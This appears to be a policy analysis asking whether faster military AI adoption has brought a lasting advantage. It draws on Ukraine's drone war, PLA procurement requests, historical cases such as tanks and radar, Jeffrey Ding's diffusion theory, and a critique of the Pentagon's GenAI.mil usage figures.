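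A soldier who thinks a missile is coming has to fire or risk being killed, but nobody dies if a drone waits too long and the enemy destroys it. Larry Lewis, who studied the Patriot shoot-downs for the Center for Naval Analyses, argues that militaries should use this advantage to let autonomous weapons hold their fire or move closer until they have a better view. That would make the weapons slower and probably more accurate, but the military would lose some drones.

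## Whether faster adoption has produced military advantage

A force might reasonably accept unreliable AI if adopting it first brought a lasting advantage. The war in Ukraine is the best place to look for such an advantage, because both armies have spent more than four years copying and countering each other's drones.

### Ukraine's update cycles

Ukraine changes its weapons far faster than any peacetime military. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026) that software updates arrive in less than a week and hardware changes every few weeks. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, by Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, cites a description of an industry that can take a product from prototype to the front "within weeks".

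In Ukraine, engineers, soldiers and repair crews share lessons from the front directly, according to *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study by Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) for the French Institute of International Relations. A government agency called Brave1 connects more than 2,000 private firms with grants, investors and official buyers. Sometimes the user and the developer are the same person. The Pioneer's *How Ukraine’s front line became a laboratory for drone innovation* describes a crew that tests and adjusts its own homemade interceptor drones while it waits for the next Russian attack. The drones' design also makes them easier to adapt. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that crews can turn the same small drone into a bomber, a scout or a radio relay by swapping parts.

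AI plays a smaller part in Ukraine's drone war than the word "drone" may suggest. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine uses it mainly to filter video and other data, and to steer a drone over the last few hundred meters if jamming cuts the pilot's link. People still make the lethal decisions. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, described both sides as racing to develop AI-guided drones, with neither having won yet. Trench Art reports that AI guidance reached short-range drones on a large scale only in 2025, and longer-range ones in 2026. Most of the war's lessons about speed therefore come from cheap drones and radio jamming, and may not apply to a language model at a headquarters.

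### How long each advantage lasted

Kostiuk and colleagues divide the drone war into eight phases. The table shows some of the main moves and adds the war at sea.

| New weapon or method | Response | How long the advantage lasted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine spots Russian columns with commercial quadcopters, spring 2022 | Russia jams them from trucks; Ukraine adds amplifiers and remote antennas by autumn | Months |
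| Pilots steer explosive drones into targets by live video, early 2023 | Jammers shrink from multi-ton trucks to devices of 1 to 30 kg during 2023 | Less than a year |
| Drones receive commands through a fiber-optic cable, which nobody can jam; Russia scales up production from November 2024 | Nets over supply roads, and weapons that shoot the drones down | Still useful, but no longer exclusive to either side |
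| Ukrainian naval drones attack Russia's Black Sea Fleet | The fleet leaves Sevastopol for Novorossiysk and improves its defenses | Years |

Russia got much of the early benefit from fiber-optic drones even though Ukraine tried them first, which counts against the idea that the first adopter wins. Ukraine began experimenting with the drones in 2022 but struggled to produce them in quantity. Russia copied the idea and built them faster. However, the cable makes the drones heavier and slower, and Army Technology cites reports that they miss as much as 80 percent of the time.

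Ukraine's lead lasted longest at sea. Kostiuk and colleagues conclude that Ukraine's naval drones pushed back Russia's far stronger fleet and secured vital export routes, although the drones did not give Ukraine control of the Black Sea. Russia can counter a new radio frequency by changing its software, but replacing a warship takes years. An early lead probably lasts longer when the enemy has to rebuild large, expensive equipment to counter it.

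### What Ukraine gained

The most quoted figure is that drones now cause at least 70 percent of front-line casualties, up from less than 10 percent in 2022. This shows how much drones matter, but not which side has benefited, because both armies use them.

Evidence about the AI itself is thin. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says its TFL-1 guidance module makes a drone four times more likely to hit its target, according to Defense One (2026). This is a manufacturer's claim, and its significance depends on the original hit rate, since a rise from 5 to 20 percent is very different from a rise from 20 to 80. Max Makarchuk, the head of AI at Brave1, told Euromaidan Press that the share of drones reaching their targets was constantly falling. The module may therefore be restoring some of the accuracy lost to Russian jamming.

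On land, the lead in drone warfare has shifted between Russia and Ukraine. Russia gained ground throughout 2025, and that August the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Drone Innovations are Likely Achieving Effects of Battlefield Air Interdiction* (2025) credited Russian drone tactics with "important advantages". In December, Kryzhanivska's *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (2025) still reported new Russian innovations every week. By April 2026, the Institute for the Study of War thought Russian drones had fallen behind because Moscow preferred to mass-produce a few models and senior commanders resisted change.

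Horowitz and colleagues credit drones with much of Ukraine's recovery, including the 78 square miles (about 0.03 percent of the country) it retook over five days in February 2026. Russian units had also reportedly just lost access to the Starlink satellite network, which may explain part of the gain. Horowitz and colleagues see "a narrow but real window of opportunity" but doubt that it will bring a settlement closer.

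Someone who favors speed can answer that a few square miles are the wrong measure, because Ukraine has fewer soldiers and less money than Russia and might have lost much more without its rapid updates. That seems likely, since a drone can become useless within weeks and a side that stops adapting will soon be in trouble. This supports fast updates, but it doesn't show that the faster side wins, because Ukraine has adapted quickly for over four years and the war continues.

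### Testing in use

Ukraine moved quickly by skipping much of the usual procurement process, but it kept testing. Kostiuk and colleagues list continuous testing among the main lessons of Ukraine's work on ground robots. The tests happen in combat, where crews usually see on video within minutes whether a drone has worked.

Ukraine can test guidance systems quickly because it has so many drones. It produced about four million robotic and autonomous systems in 2025, or roughly 77,000 a week. Engineers need about 300 flights of each guidance system to tell one that hits 20 percent of the time from one that hits 30 percent. Ukraine could collect that data in a day. The Pentagon's "drone dominance" program had ordered 22,320 drones by about June 2026 but received fewer than 3,000, so the same comparison would use up a fifth of the drones it had received.

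The Australian Army Research Centre urges allied countries to adopt an accelerated innovation cycle and learn from Ukraine's defense industry. They can copy some of Ukraine's practices, such as direct contact between engineers and crews, but not its constant stream of combat results. A peacetime force that drops its formal tests without finding another source of such information will know less than Ukraine does about how well its weapons work.

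As with the US Navy's drone boats in the Middle East, testing in use works better when mistakes do little harm than when they are rare and serious. Horowitz and colleagues mention a Ukrainian naval drone that drifted off course because of electronic warfare and exploded in a port in Romania, a NATO country. Ukraine may have to accept that kind of risk to survive, but a country at peace would find it much harder to justify.

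Soldiers also learn more slowly than engineers can change software. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, Ukraine's biggest lesson from the war is that it needs to train people early, because it has found no way to shorten the training.

### China's record

The case for taking risks to win a race depends on which AI systems China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), has put into use, but the best public evidence covers what it wants to buy.

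Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List*. The PLA asked for software to track ships, recommend targets, make deepfakes and predict political unrest. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

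Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experiments and rapid prototyping, and argue that it should push the US to reform its procurement. This is fair evidence that the PLA is trying to move quickly. But a request doesn't show that a supplier delivered a product, that the product worked, or that a unit used it. The dataset leaves out classified documents and contains no requests for major weapons.

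Newer documents have the same limitation. Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, according to BusinessWorld. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one request for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. China displayed ground robots, underwater drones and autonomous combat aircraft at a parade in September 2025, The Decoder reports. These are signs of serious investment, but a parade doesn't show how many units have such equipment or can use it in combat.

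*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET paper by Sam Bresnick, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. In them, Chinese defense experts complained of poor military data and inadequate testing, and questioned whether AI systems were trustworthy. The articles predate DeepSeek's best-known models. Better models may have solved some of the technical problems, but better models alone would not give the PLA realistic combat data, which it has had little chance to collect since its last major war, against Vietnam in 1979.

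According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA also hopes that software that helps commanders make decisions will compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. This could backfire, because officers who struggle to make good decisions may also struggle to notice when the software is wrong, as Patriot crews did in 2003.

US government assessments cover China's intentions for military AI more than its actual use. The Pentagon describes a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which the PLA would use AI to find and strike weak points in an enemy's network of sensors, communications and weapons. The US intelligence agencies' 2025 threat assessment said that China wanted to replace the US as the most influential AI power by 2030, but that goal covers AI across the whole country, not just in the military. Trump's 2025 AI plan called for comparisons of adoption that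 would help here, but no public version appears to be available.

Based on public information, the US appears to be ahead in using military AI. Its forces used AI to help plan thousands of strikes on Iran, and nothing comparable is publicly known about the PLA. Hegseth says in his own strategy that the US leads. China's clearest advantage is in manufacturing. In the first year of the war in Ukraine, nearly all of Ukraine's drones relied on Chinese parts, and about 38 percent still did in 2025. China could probably equip a large drone force quickly, but that force would still have to learn to use its drones well.

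If the US is ahead, someone defending faster adoption would have to show that the lead is shrinking and that particular safeguards are the reason. The PLA's short deadlines make the first claim plausible but have no bearing on the second. Secret intelligence may support a different conclusion. If so, officials could publish at least that conclusion in general terms, since they are asking the country to accept more risk because of it.

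### Early adopters in earlier wars

History offers examples on both sides, and being early helped most when a force had worked out how to use the new technology.

Britain first sent tanks into battle in September 1916. According to the Army War College, armies initially assigned tanks to the infantry, so the tanks advanced no faster than a soldier could walk. France was another early adopter, and in May 1940 it had more tanks than the German army that attacked it, and many of the French tanks had thicker armor. But France spread a large share of its tanks among its infantry, and many lacked good radios. Germany had started later because the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having tanks. It put its tanks in armored divisions with their own infantry, artillery and radios, and defeated France in six weeks. French generals made other serious mistakes, so the use of tanks doesn't fully explain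 the defeat, but France's early adoption did not prevent it.

The Royal Navy had a similar experience with aircraft carriers. In 1918 it commissioned HMS Argus, the first carrier with a full-length flat deck. That same year the new Royal Air Force, which had other priorities, took over the navy's planes and controlled them for most of the next two decades. By the start of the Second World War, the American and Japanese navies had better carrier aircraft. Britain's early lead still had some value, since 21 old biplanes from a British carrier crippled much of the Italian battle fleet at Taranto in 1940.

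Radar in the Battle of Britain is the best counterexample. Germany's radar sets were more advanced in some ways, but Britain was first to build radar into a complete air defense system. Coastal stations reported to a central headquarters, which combined their reports with those of human observers and passed orders to fighter squadrons. In 1940 this let a smaller force meet German raids without keeping planes in the air all day. Many historians consider the system decisive.

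Britain fielded a crude radar system early and then used the time before the Battle of Britain to fix it, so both sides of the current debate can cite its history. Robert Watson-Watt, who led the work on radar, favored giving the forces the third-best design, because the second-best would come too late and the best would never come. That supports Hegseth's argument for speed. But the air force began practicing interceptions in 1936, before most of the radar stations existed, and it kept finding faults. In September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, a false alarm led Spitfires to shoot down two British Hurricanes, killing a pilot. The air force hurried to fit its planes with equipment that identified them as friendly, and had ten months to improve its procedures before the battle began.

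India may be repeating the less successful pattern. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* says that India deployed Akashteer, an AI-supported air-defense network, in 2024 before it had finished writing the procedures for using it. This gave India a short-term advantage, but its doctrine lagged behind the technology.

### Jeffrey Ding on diffusion

Jeffrey Ding is known for a theory about why some great powers overtake others. In the interview *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he told Wang that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that spread general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, across their whole economies, and not necessarily those that monopolized the newest inventions. He therefore emphasizes education and training that give many people the skills to use a technology.

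Electricity shows why the gains from a new technology can take decades. Early factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and left the rest of the factory unchanged, so they gained little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and could rearrange the factory around the work. Owners needed electricians, new machines and managers willing to change their habits, and most of these arrived a generation after the first power stations.

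Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* argues that general-purpose technologies affect military power broadly but slowly, and partly through the rest of the economy. Electricity, for example, helps an army by powering its radios and by letting factories at home produce more shells. A country with a strong civilian industry in such a technology therefore has an advantage that a rival can't quickly remove by buying the same equipment.

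Ding and Hegseth agree that using a technology matters more than inventing it, but disagree on what to do about it. If the benefits of AI arrive over 20 years, it makes little difference whether the Pentagon receives a model 30 or 120 days after its release. Broad training, usable data and a supply of technically skilled people matter much more. On this view, GenAI.mil, which serves the whole department, could be more valuable than an elite drone unit if people learn to use it for more than writing memos.

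One objection is that a war may start before the slow benefits arrive. If China attacked Taiwan in two years, the quality of American technical education in 2045 would not affect the outcome. A narrow use of AI, such as finding a flaw in an enemy's network, might also give a decisive advantage within hours. AI may also spread faster than electricity did, because an office can start using it without rewiring the building.

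These are good reasons to adopt some tools quickly, but they don't refute Ding. Access to AI is spreading very fast, while his theory concerns the slower process of reorganizing work. Ukraine's experience supports a mixed view, since its software changes in days but training still takes as long as it did before.

### What GenAI.mil's user figures measure

When Hegseth launched GenAI.mil in December 2025, he promised that by mastering it "we will outpace our adversaries", according to Arroyo. Since then the Pentagon has mostly reported how many people use it, and even that number is hard to determine.

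In June 2026 Emil Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", up from 80,000 in December, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). That is an increase of exactly 1,775 percent, so the percentage the Pentagon advertised that month almost certainly came from these figures. The percentage measures growth in the number of users since a time when most of them had no approved tool at work.

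The claim of daily use is doubtful. Two weeks later the CDAO (2026) said that over 1.6 million people "have used" the platform since it opened. If both statements were right, nearly everyone who had ever tried it was using it every day. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) gives official figures from May of 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts, or about 44 prompts per user in more than five months. If 1.5 million people each sent one prompt a day, they would reach 57 million in 38 days.

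Use has grown since then. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives a more useful figure because it specifies the period. Two million is about 57 percent of the 3.5 million potential users Michael counts, which is impressive for a platform less than a year old.

GenAI.mil's usage figures are still weak evidence about fighting. In June Michael himself said, "we're not talking about the warfighters", and described the users as average employees. Some of them were following Hegseth's order to use the platform daily. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) found mixed reactions in the first weeks. DefenseScoop's *Improved but incomplete*, a later review by a user, said that the platform had improved but often required "clunky workarounds" that slowed people down. Prompt counts can also rise when the platform works poorly, because users may need more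 prompts to finish a task.

Time saved is a better measure than log-ins. Michael said AI could cut the work on an annual report to Congress from 200 hours to five. An Army captain who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force said in November an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another tool cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds.

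These savings may well be real, but officials chose the examples, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether time spent checking and correcting the results was counted. Evidence on quality is weaker still. Fortune (2026) reported that one official told an audience a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil to write its best report in five years. Constantin (2026) noted in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* that the Pentagon had not disclosed error rates or other assessments of quality.

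Commercial tests of AI models can't fill this gap. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* notes that a software bug fixed by a model can be given a price, but military success involves several things at once, including risk to the force and to the mission. The Pentagon would have to measure these itself.

| Question | Public evidence | A better measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
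| Do people find it useful? | Over 2 million users in one week | How many return to it for the same task when they are free not to |
| Does it save time? | A few examples chosen by officials | Total hours, including corrections, compared with similar teams that lack the tool |
| Is the work any good? | One official's praise | Errors found by reviewers who don't know whether AI was involved |
| Are units better prepared? | No published figures found | Aircraft ready to fly, spare parts delivered on time, network intrusions caught |
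| Would they fight better? | No published figures found | Results of exercises against an opponent who adapts, including missed targets and friendly fire |

Spare parts would be a good place to start measuring whether faster adoption has helped, because the services can count the aircraft that sit idle waiting for them. An official at the Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, said in October that some weapon parts take two to five years to reach the troops, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). The agency hopes AI will help it predict shortages earlier. If it does, fewer aircraft will sit idle.

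To know whether AI caused the improvement, the Pentagon also needs to compare units that have a tool with units that don't. Hegseth gave up the easiest comparison when he opened GenAI.mil to everyone at once. But the task force builds its tools with individual units before spreading them, so it could choose at random which units get a new tool first. The others would wait a few months, and the Pentagon would learn whether the tool was worth spreading.
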